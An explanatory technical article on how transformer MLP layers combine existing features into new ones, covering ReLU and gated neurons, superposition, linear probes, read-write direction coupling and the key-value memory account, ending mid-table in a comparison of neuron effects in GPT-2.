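# How MLP Layers Compose Existing Features into New Ones

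## What an MLP layer is and what counts as a new feature

Transformers, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other large language model, alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, and MLP layers transform what the network holds at each word separately. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feedforward network", or FFN, instead.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes MLP layers as the part of the network that mainly transforms and generates its internal features. In a made-up example, an MLP layer might combine "this word is York" and "the word before it was New" to produce "this is an American place name". Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, has to explain how MLP layers do this.

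### The layer and its neurons

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then computes another vector at each position and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's first vector and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

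An attention layer can move information from one position in the residual stream to another. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using the same weights. So if a feature depends on two different words, attention has to bring information about both to a single position before an MLP can combine them.

The plain form of the layer is

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b)

Here x is the residual stream vector at one position. The matrix W_in maps it to a longer vector, typically four times as long, and b shifts each entry by a constant. The function f acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, f was ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W_out then maps the result back to the length of x so that it can be added to the stream. Real models usually also add a second constant after W_out and rescale x before the layer, but most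 analyses leave both out to keep the algebra short.

Each entry of the long middle vector, together with its weights, is a neuron. Written neuron by neuron, the same formula becomes a sum:

MLP(x) = Σ_j f(r_j · x + b_j) w_j

The neuron's read direction, r_j, is row j of W_in. The dot product r_j · x measures how far the residual stream x points in that direction. The neuron's write direction, w_j, is column j of W_out. The neuron turns x into one number, its activation, and adds w_j multiplied by that number to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls r_j and w_j the neuron's key weight and value weight.

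Most current models use a gated form instead, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) set out along with several relatives:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The sign ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smoothed ReLU, close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, with a shallow dip below zero in between. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted this gated form, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A gated neuron contributes SiLU(g_j · x)(u_j · x) w_j, so it has two read directions, g_j for the gate and u_j for the other factor, but one write direction, w_j. Since u_j · x can be negative, a gated neuron can add its write direction to the stream or subtract it, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it.

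### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket being open. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the dot product of the activations with this direction gives the feature's strength. Some of the support for it comes from intervention experiments. When researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted to the topic of the bridge.

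In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version: GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, and several models place numbers along a spiral. The weak version is compatible with these cases but, as Lee and colleagues complain, hard to falsify. "Direction" is therefore best treated as a working definition of a feature that covers many cases but not all. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other uses of the word "feature", including the entries of a learned dictionary and the nodes of a circuit.

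A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. This causes interference, since reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two on-or-off features are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, and both readings are right unless both features are on at once, in which case h is zero and both are wrong. If each feature is independently on one time in a hundred, this failure happens one time in ten thousand. The method therefore depends on features being rare. It also depends on the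 nonlinear reading, because the best linear reading of h leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Superposition produces such neurons because many feature directions have to share few neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are turned 45 degrees away from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

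The standard tool for separating superposed features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most entries to zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. The number of entries active at once is called the L0, a term researchers also use for the number of active neurons or other components.

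### What "new" means

In one sense, no layer produces anything new, because an MLP computes its output from x and so cannot add information that x lacked. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, started from this point and concluded that information content is the wrong thing to measure. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, without altering the network. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images, and the error fell almost steadily with depth to 31% near the top. The pixels already contained the information needed to classify the images, and the layers made it easier for a linear probe to use.

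Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this idea a definition. Fix a family V of predictors that an observer may use. The usable information that X carries about Y is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach, first without X and then with it. If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, and no processing can raise it. If V is smaller, processing can. Their example is an encrypted message, which in principle carries as much information as the plain text and in practice is useless to any reader until someone decrypts it.

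For MLP layers, the natural choice of V is the set of linear readouts, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. A feature is new if a linear readout can recover it after the layer but none could before. A purely linear layer can never create a new feature. Suppose it maps x to Ax, and a probe w reads some property from the result. Then w · (Ax) = (Aᵀw) · x, so the probe Aᵀw could have read the same property from x. Stacking linear layers doesn't change this, since the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that two of them are equivalent to a single linear layer.

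A conjunction is the simplest feature that re-mixing cannot produce. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let a readout have the form g(a,b) = pa + qb + c for any numbers p, q and c. Then g(0,0) + g(1,1) and g(1,0) + g(0,1) both equal p + q + 2c. For "a AND b", the first sum is 1 and the second is 0, so no choice of p, q and c works.

| a | b | a AND b | Closest linear readout: a/2 + b/2 − 1/4 | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
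|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The closest linear readout of "a AND b" is off by a quarter in every row, and no linear readout has a smaller worst-case error. One ReLU gets all four rows right. Once the conjunction has its own direction, other combinations are just weighted sums: "a or b" is a + b − (a AND b), and "exactly one of a and b" is a + b − 2(a AND b). The argument requires all four cases to occur. If the data never contain b without a, for example, a linear readout can match the conjunction exactly, and a probe trained on such data will find a "new" feature that no MLP had to build.

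The linear readout in the table is wrong in every row, but its value for the last row is well above the others, so a yes-or-no probe with a cut-off at 1/2 would classify every case correctly. Whether the conjunction was already readable therefore depends on the standard used. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish two standards. A feature is linearly separable if some cut-off on a linear readout divides the cases where it is on from those where it is off. It is ε-linearly represented if some readout vector r gives its value to within ε on every input, |r · x − f(x)| < ε. They prove that linearly separable features may be of no use to the next layer, because the gap between on and off can be so narrow that no MLP can produce even a separable version of their conjunction. Features that are ε-linearly represented do combine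 if ε is small enough. This stricter standard is the one that matters for composition, and by it "a AND b" is new whenever ε is below 1/4.

The weaker standard also fails in a trained network, OthelloGPT, a small transformer that other researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a disc is black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belongs to the player about to move reached 99%. Ownership and turn together determine colour, since a disc is black if it belongs to the mover and Black is to move, or if neither is true. This is the reverse of the "exactly one" pattern, and no linear readout of ownership and turn can separate it, even with a cut-off. The low accuracy is consistent with a network that represents ownership and turn but has no direction for colour.

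A feature can also become readable without design or training. In a small image network with random, untrained weights, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. Being able to read a feature after an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Why neurons are a natural place to look

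The function f acts on each neuron's value separately, so the neurons' axes matter in a way that the residual stream's axes don't. Without f, we could rotate the middle vector by any amount and undo the rotation in W_out without changing the layer's output, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. With f, the same rotation can change the output. For example, ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) to two neurons into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes of this sort a privileged basis and uses the word "neuron" only for them. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

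Nothing like this happens along the residual stream, since layers only add to it. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically. The architecture permits this, but training may still favour some axes over others. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this by matching each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in another. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is small, but it appeared in all 12 comparisons. One possible cause is the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights in training, because common optimisers treat each coordinate separately. Residual stream coordinates are therefore not wholly arbitrary, but a single coordinate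 is still a poor indicator of what the stream contains.

### Ablation and the Jacobian

Ablation is one of two common ways to test what a component of an MLP does. A researcher sets a neuron, a feature or a whole layer to zero, or to its average value over many texts, then runs the model again and checks what got worse. This shows whether the model uses a feature, since a feature can be strongly active without affecting the output.

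The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes to a layer's input, rather than removals. Each entry in this matrix is the rate at which one number in the output changes as one number in the input changes. A linear layer has the same Jacobian at every input, but an MLP's Jacobian depends on the input x, because x determines which neurons are active. With ReLU, it is the sum of w_j r_jᵀ over the active neurons.

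The two tests can disagree because the Jacobian is exact for very small changes to the inputs but can mislead about larger ones. In the conjunction above, ReLU(a + b − 1), the output at a = b = 1 changes one for one with either input. The Jacobian therefore predicts that removing both inputs will lower the output by 2, but it actually falls by 1. At a = b = 0 the Jacobian is zero, even though raising both inputs to 1 would raise the output to 1.

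Anyone with a model's weights can compute every activation in its MLP layers on any text, but explaining these weights and activations in terms of features is difficult. When an MLP layer adds a new feature to the residual stream, an explanation has to identify which existing features the layer combined, by what operation, and through which neurons. We also need a way to tell whether the explanation describes what the model itself computes.

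## How one neuron combines the features it reads

A neuron's weights and bias determine which combination of features makes it fire.

### Logic with ReLU neurons

Let a and b again be features that are either 0 or 1. In the AND neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), the bias of −1 cancels one active feature and leaves something over only if both are on. Other weights and biases give other functions:

| a | b | AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Rough OR: ReLU(a + b) | Exact OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | a but not b: ReLU(a − b) | Exactly one: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) |
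|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of zero, the neuron fires if either feature is on, but it outputs 2 when both are on. An exact OR uses a neuron that fires only when both features are off. Its write direction is negative, so when it fires, it reduces a constant of 1 to 0. A neuron with a positive weight on a and a negative weight on b computes "a but not b".

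Two ReLU neurons can detect when exactly one of two features, a and b, is active. One reads a − b, the other reads b − a, and both write to the same direction, so their outputs add up to ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) = |a − b|. A single ReLU neuron can't do this. Its input before the ReLU is a linear readout of a and b, so the values for (0,0) and (1,1) can't both lie below the values for (1,0) and (0,1), or both above them. ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, so it can't create that separation.

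The same arithmetic extends to more inputs. With n features of weight 1, a bias of −(n − 1) makes the neuron fire only if all of them are on, and a bias of −(k − 1) makes it fire if at least k are.

These neurons depend on features having predictable strengths. If a can reach 2, then ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when a = 2 and b = 0, the same as when both features are on at strength 1. Interference from other features causes a similar problem by adding stray input. A more negative bias helps when only one feature is on. For example, 2 ReLU(a + b − 1.5) has the same four outputs as the AND neuron, and with one feature on it still outputs 0 despite up to 0.5 of stray input. But it doubles any stray input when both features are on.

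*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes the best-known example of this kind of composition, a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. The neuron takes input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies in the layer below. Windows excite it when they are in the upper part of its field of view and inhibit it when they are in the lower part, and wheels do the reverse. The neuron adds up evidence for a car and uses negative weights to rule out the wrong arrangement. In the next layer, however, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern of excitation and inhibition in language models, where the inputs are directions in the residual stream and have no image positions.

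### Gated neurons as multipliers

Gated neurons combine features differently. A gated neuron's activation is SiLU(g)u, where g = g_j · x is the gate value and u = u_j · x is the up value. For large positive g, this is close to the product gu.

A product is a more robust AND than a thresholded sum. If the gate reads feature a and the up direction reads feature b, the activation is zero whenever either feature is absent, however strong the other is. One gated neuron can also compute "exactly one" if a constant is added to the up value. For example, let the gate value be g = a + b and the up value be u = 2 − a − b, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The activation is 0 when neither feature is on, because g is 0, and when both are on, because u is 0. When exactly one is on, the activation is SiLU(1) × 1, or about 0.73.

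*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) describes plain MLPs as building functions from straight pieces and gated MLPs as building them from quadratic pieces. Doubling the number of parameters cut the approximation error to a quarter for plain MLPs and to an eighth for gated ones. But gating may help in practice for a different reason. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) attributes the benefit mainly to easier optimisation, since gating made little difference to how well a trained model generalised to new data.

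The product can be rewritten as a difference of two squares:

gu = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

Here g + u is the reading along the direction g_j + u_j, and g − u is the reading along g_j − u_j. The activation is strongly positive when g + u is large and g − u is small, and strongly negative when the reverse is true. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its output. They call "up plus gate" and "up minus gate" its effective encoders, meaning the directions that a strongly active neuron responds to. The neuron's negative side fires when x points along gate minus up, the opposite of up minus gate. The two directions are perpendicular if g_j and u_j have the same length, because (g_j + u_j) · (g_j − u_j) = ‖g_j‖² − ‖u_j‖².

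For example, in a stream with two dimensions, a neuron might have a gate direction of (1, 0) and an up direction of (0, 1). At x = (4, 3), the gate value is 4 and the up value is 3. Their product is (7² − 1²)/4 = 12, and the neuron's actual activation is SiLU(4) × 3 = 11.78. This input lies close to the sum direction (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.99. At x = (4, −3), the product is (1² − 7²)/4 = −12 and the activation is −11.78, so the neuron subtracts its write direction from the stream instead of adding it.

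The neuron picks out one direction per sign because models rescale x to a roughly fixed length before the layer. Among inputs of the same length, those closest to the effective direction produce the highest activations. An input of length 5 gives a product of at most 12.5, and only when it points exactly along (1, 1). The input (12, 1) gives a product of 12, even though its cosine with (1, 1) is only 0.76, because its length is about 12.

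### Where the product approximation breaks

The product overstates the activation by a factor of 1 + e^(−g), which depends only on the gate:

| Gate g | Up u | Product gu | Activation SiLU(g)u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 11.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 8.77 |
| −1 | −3 | 3 | 0.81 |
| −4 | −3 | 12 | 0.22 |

At a gate value of 4, the true activation is 2% below the product, and at 1 it is 27% below. The error is larger in the fourth and fifth rows. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative gate has a small activation unless the up value is very large. The product has the right sign in every row, but its magnitude can be off by a factor of fifty. The approximation can also be poor when the activation is large, because a large up value can make up for a weak gate, as in the third row.

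Trained models rely on the range in which the approximation works. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* removed, capped or damped large positive gate values in trained models without retraining them. Depending on the method, the loss rose by 0.03 to 0.40 in a model with 9 million parameters and by 0.12 to 0.96 in one with 30 million. However, networks can learn to manage without near-multiplication. Models trained from the start with a gate that fades out at large values performed nearly as well as ordinary ones.

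Neurons also use the range in which the approximation fails. For *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data, on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each neuron's gate and up values were positive or negative. One neuron in the last layer writes towards the word "again", while both of its read directions point away from it. In 68% of cases its gate value was positive and its up value negative, and the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron's connection with "again" was clearest in the 17% of cases where both values were negative. Many of its largest activations in those cases came where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". Two negative factors make a positive activation, so the neuron slightly raised the score for "again". A search for the neuron's largest activations overall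 would have missed these cases.

A single neuron is weak evidence, but a broader experiment supports the same conclusion. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that zeroing negative values in a small group of neurons, in models with smooth activations, sharply damaged the models' grammar. A control intervention did as much damage to the models' overall predictions, but it left grammar largely intact and did more harm on other benchmarks. Treating SiLU as a slightly rounded ReLU therefore ignores negative values that these models use.

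### What the neuron writes back

An MLP writes into the same stream that it reads, so we can compare each neuron's write direction with its read direction. Suppose a neuron reads along (1, 0) and has an activation of 1. If it writes (0, 1), it adds something in a direction it did not read. If it writes (1, 0), it strengthens what it read, and if it writes (−1, 0), it weakens it. If it writes a mixture such as (−0.6, 0.8), it removes some of what it read and adds something else.

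All three kinds of write can create new features, because the neuron is nonlinear. For example, suppose a stream holds a and b as its two coordinates, and a neuron with activation ReLU(a + b − 1) reads along (1, 1) and writes back along the same direction. When both features are on, the stream moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), and otherwise it doesn't change. This write only strengthens what the neuron read, but it reduces the worst-case error of the best linear readout of "a AND b" from 1/4 to 1/8.

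If the neuron writes (−1, −1) instead, it moves the stream from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The first coordinate now represents "a but not b", the second represents "b but not a", and their sum represents "exactly one of a and b". No linear readout could have produced any of these from the original stream. So a weakening neuron can also create features, and the angle between a neuron's read and write directions doesn't determine whether it created one. A perpendicular write may also duplicate a feature that an earlier layer already wrote to the stream.

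The angles do show what kind of update is common. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured them in 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They counted two directions as related if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gave six classes, each of which they illustrated with a neuron from OLMo-7B:

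| Class | Up direction and write direction | Gate direction and write direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Aligned | Related | Raises "review" where the model already expects it |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned | Unrelated | Raises "well" after "Oh" |
| Depletion | Opposed | Related | The "again" neuron described above |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Unrelated | Raises "these" where "today" or "nowadays" would fit |
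| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Raises "when" in proportion to signs of a time expression |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Raises "there" after "here or" |

Only the sign of the first comparison matters, because reversing both the up and write directions leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze chose examples that were easy to interpret, all from the last few layers, so the examples illustrate the classes but don't show what a typical neuron does.

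In Llama-3.2-3B, three quarters of the neurons were in the orthogonal-output class. The share dropped to about half in layers 7 to 11, where most of the rest were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between up and write directions was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. This fits Gerstner and Schütze's hypothesis that models first elaborate on the concepts in the stream and later remove what is not needed to predict the next word. They did not test the hypothesis by ablating the neurons.

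Even neurons classed as strengthening rarely copy what they read. When the write direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the up direction, its perpendicular component is 87% as long as the whole vector. At a cosine of 0.8, it is still 60% as long. This component can carry a related idea that was not in the input. Gerstner and Schütze suggest, for example, that such a neuron may read "Ireland" and write something closer to "Dublin".

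They also found that the gate and up directions of most neurons are nearly perpendicular, even in neurons where both seem to check for the same concept. They call this double checking. A concept in the direction (1, 1) has a cosine of about 0.7 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a neuron can test for it with two perpendicular readings. Ignoring the neuron's weak response when both readings are negative, its activation is positive only when both are positive. This covers a quarter of the plane, while a single reading would accept half. The concept lies along the sum of the gate and up directions, which is also the effective direction given by the product identity.

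*Weakening Neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2026) later divided gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones by comparing them with mismatched pairs of read and write directions. According to its subtitle, the weakening neurons have an "outsize influence".

### Most neurons oppose what they read

The cosine between one neuron's read and write directions doesn't show that training paired those two directions specifically. If a layer's read directions as a group tend to point away from its write directions, even a random pair will look opposed. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) designed a test to distinguish these two explanations in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*. They trained models with 29 million, 124 million and 405 million parameters on web text, using at least three random seeds for each size. The models use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, and have no gates.

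The re-pairing test keeps every read direction and every write direction in a layer but shuffles which belongs to which. The test statistic measures how closely the layer's Jacobian J, which is a sum of one term per neuron, resembles its own transpose:

C(J) = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²

The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and C ranges from −1 to 1. For a single neuron, C is the squared cosine between its read and write directions. In every trained model, the real pairing of read and write directions scored higher than all 999 random re-pairings, but at initialisation it fell within their range. Training had therefore matched each neuron's read and write directions to each other. This result is for the layer as a whole, however. In the middle layers, only about a third of the symmetry came from neurons writing along their own read directions, and the rest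 came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes.

Since squaring removes the sign, Oh and colleagues needed a second measure to tell strengthening from weakening. Their pairing coordinate is

m_j = r̄_j · w_j

where w_j is the write direction and r̄_j is the effective read direction: the change in the neuron's activation for small changes to the stream, averaged over a sample of text. For a ReLU neuron, if we ignore the rescaling before the layer, r̄_j is the read direction multiplied by the fraction of the time the neuron is active. A negative m_j means that when something pushes the stream along the read direction, the neuron on average pushes back.

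In the 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons had a negative pairing coordinate, compared with half at initialisation. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the share was 98.5%. The 83.2% figure is based on only eight token positions, too few to determine the sign for weakly coupled neurons, and the share was closer to 95% in a count reported with the training histories. Coupling strength varied widely, with between 3% and 12% of a layer's neurons accounting for half of the total squared coupling.

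The sign of the coupling settled early in training. In five GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained, the strongest neurons in a typical layer were mostly opposed after 200 steps, when their coupling was 1% of its final size. The sign also depended on word order. When Oh and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in the training text, the opposed neurons did not form, although training still matched read and write directions in some way. Keeping the order within groups of four tokens restored more than half of the coupling.

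In another experiment, they shuffled the write directions of the smallest models partway through training and then resumed it. Each neuron's write direction moved back towards the one originally paired with its read direction, while the read directions barely moved. Except after the latest shuffle, the loss returned to within 0.004 of its normal value even though the write directions recovered only partly. A model can evidently perform as well with a different pairing of read and write directions, so the task does not require a particular one.

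Oh and colleagues traced the effects of every neuron's output in the 405-million-parameter models. About seven in ten neurons wrote against their own read direction, affected neurons in later layers, and had little direct effect on the scores for the next token. One in twelve moved those scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two candidates, and most of these were in the last quarter of the layers. A given neuron's effect was spread across about 1,800 of the 4,096 neurons in the next layer, and it faded with distance. After four layers it was about three fifths of what the stream alone would carry, and after twelve it was about a fifth.

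This partly supports the idea that neurons make new features. Most of them compute intermediate results that later neurons use, as the wheel and window detectors do for the car detector. But the car detector example suggests that a neuron adds a new feature and leaves the features it read unchanged, whereas most neurons in these models also weaken the features that made them fire. They may be replacing those features, as in the example where a weakening neuron turned a and b into "a but not b" and "b but not a", or they may be keeping the residual stream from growing too large. In one model, 381 of the most strongly coupled neurons were opposed, and 373 of those made the stream vector shorter on average. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces this arrangement.

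The percentages also don't measure how strongly each neuron's write direction opposes its read direction, because any angle above 90 degrees counts. A neuron whose write direction has a cosine of −0.1 to its read direction is included, even though 99.5% of the write direction's length is perpendicular to the read direction. A neuron that opposes its read direction can still favor the correct answer, and 167 of those 381 neurons raised the score of the correct next token relative to other tokens.

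### Why gated models are harder to classify

The results for gated models seem to contradict each other. Gerstner and Schütze used the weights and found mostly aligned neurons in the early-middle layers. Oh and colleagues compared the weights directly in the first layer of OLMo-1B, a gated model, and likewise found that only one neuron in 200 was opposed. But when they used the pairing coordinate, they found that all but one in 200 were opposed.

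The negative part of SiLU explains most of the difference. A neuron whose up and write directions are aligned strengthens the direction it reads when its gate is open. With a gate value of −1 and an up value of 3, its activation is −0.81, so it subtracts a little of that same direction. By the end of training, about 84% of the neurons in the first quarter of OLMo-1B's layers had a gate that was negative on average, so their many weak responses outweigh the strong ones in the average. When Oh and colleagues left out the contributions from negative gates, the two measures agreed on 90–92% of neurons in every gated model they tested.

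Both measures are correct, but they describe different cases. The weights show what a neuron does when its gate is open, and the pairing coordinate shows how it responds to small changes over ordinary text, where its gate is usually closed. The open-gate case is probably more relevant to how a neuron combines features, because the neuron makes its largest contributions then. But the "again" neuron was most interpretable when its gate was negative, so the weak responses can't be dismissed as noise.

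The real pairing also beat every random re-pairing in a small gated model that Oh and colleagues trained alongside a matching GELU one, though by about a third of the margin. They traced the later effects of every neuron only in the ungated 405-million-parameter models. The finding that seven in ten neurons oppose what they read and pass their output to later layers therefore has not been shown for gated MLPs, which most current language models use.

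## MLP layers as key-value memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), an early account of MLP layers, treats every neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's read direction is its key, and its write direction is its value. The key matches a pattern in the text, and the value raises the scores of tokens likely to come next. In the paper's illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value favours "while". Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested the idea on a model that is small by current standards and has no gates. Much of the later work on how models store facts started from this account, although several of its claims have since needed correcting.

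### How an MLP resembles a memory

A neural memory holds a list of keys k_i, each paired with a value v_i. Given an input x, it scores each key by the dot product k_i · x, turns the scores into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values. An MLP layer does nearly the same thing:

Neural memory: Σ_i softmax_i(k · x) v_i

MLP layer: Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The MLP doesn't normalise its activations this way. Suppose three keys have scores of 2, 1 and −1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while ReLU gives 2, 1 and 0. If a fourth key also scores 2, the first key's softmax weight falls to 0.41, but its ReLU activation stays at 2. In a softmax memory, raising one entry's weight lowers the others, which suits it to fetching one item. In an MLP, any number of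 entries can be fully active at once, and their values add up.

This looser retrieval may also affect what each neuron responds to. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, describes a hypothesis that a less precise function such as ReLU makes unrelated facts more likely to share a key, which would make neurons polysemantic.

Geva and colleagues left the biases out of their formula, as many analyses do, but the bias determines whether a neuron computes an AND or a rough OR. Saying that a text "matches" a key therefore doesn't specify how the parts of the pattern combine.

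### What the keys and values contained

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and, for each key, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a key's 25 sentence beginnings. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65–80% of the retrieved texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning, such as text about television shows, were more common in layers 10 to 16.

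Three texts out of 25 is a lenient standard, and the study did not apply it to random directions for comparison. The study also covered only each neuron's strongest activations. The average of 3.6 patterns per key suggests that many keys respond to a mix of patterns. One key in layer 5 responded mostly to text ending in "press", whether the text was about pressing a button or a press conference, but two of its 25 texts ended in "switched". A list of such texts describes when the neuron fires, but not which features it reads from the residual stream.

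To interpret the values, the researchers multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-scoring token matched the token that followed the text that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Most values failed the test even in these layers, though it is a strict test because it compares one token with one text.

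Some neurons in late layers fit the key-value account well. One neuron's value favoured "part", and 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". Of the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 46 correctly predicted the next word of at least one of their key's top 50 texts.

A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, between 10% and 50% of the total. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token differed from the top token of every individual value. Geva and colleagues called this composition, but addition alone can produce it. Suppose "cat", "dog" and "horse" score 3, 2 and 0 under one value, and 0, 2 and 3 under another. The sums are 3, 4 and 3, so "dog" ranks first although it was neither value's top token. Addition is linear, so it can't create a new feature in the sense used here. The nonlinear step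 comes earlier, when each neuron's activation depends on a combination of features, and the 68% figure doesn't measure that.

### Values as concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked at more than each value's top token in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If a neuron with activation m and value vector v adds mv to the residual stream, it multiplies the unnormalised probability of token w by exp(m e_w · v), where e_w is that token's row of the output matrix. Each value therefore raises the unnormalised probabilities of some tokens and lowers those of others. Annotators examined the 30 tokens most favoured by each of 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2.

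They could assign 55% of these tokens to a recognisable concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. For example, one GPT-2 value gave high scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". These concepts appeared in every layer, unlike the match with the next word, so a value can represent a recognisable idea without predicting a particular word.

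The total output of a layer was harder to interpret than its individual values. Excluding stopwords and punctuation, annotators could assign a concept to only 20% of the output's top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 12% in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues acknowledged that values might combine into meanings that none of them has alone. If so, interpreting the values one at a time would miss some of the features a layer adds.

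The 2020 study had suggested that an MLP layer might work by vetoing the token currently in the lead. The 2022 study found more support for promotion. It measured how the ten strongest neurons in a layer affected tokens that took the lead and tokens that lost it:

| Token in GPT-2 | Strongest push up | Average push | Strongest push down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lead and kept it | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
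| Lost the lead | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

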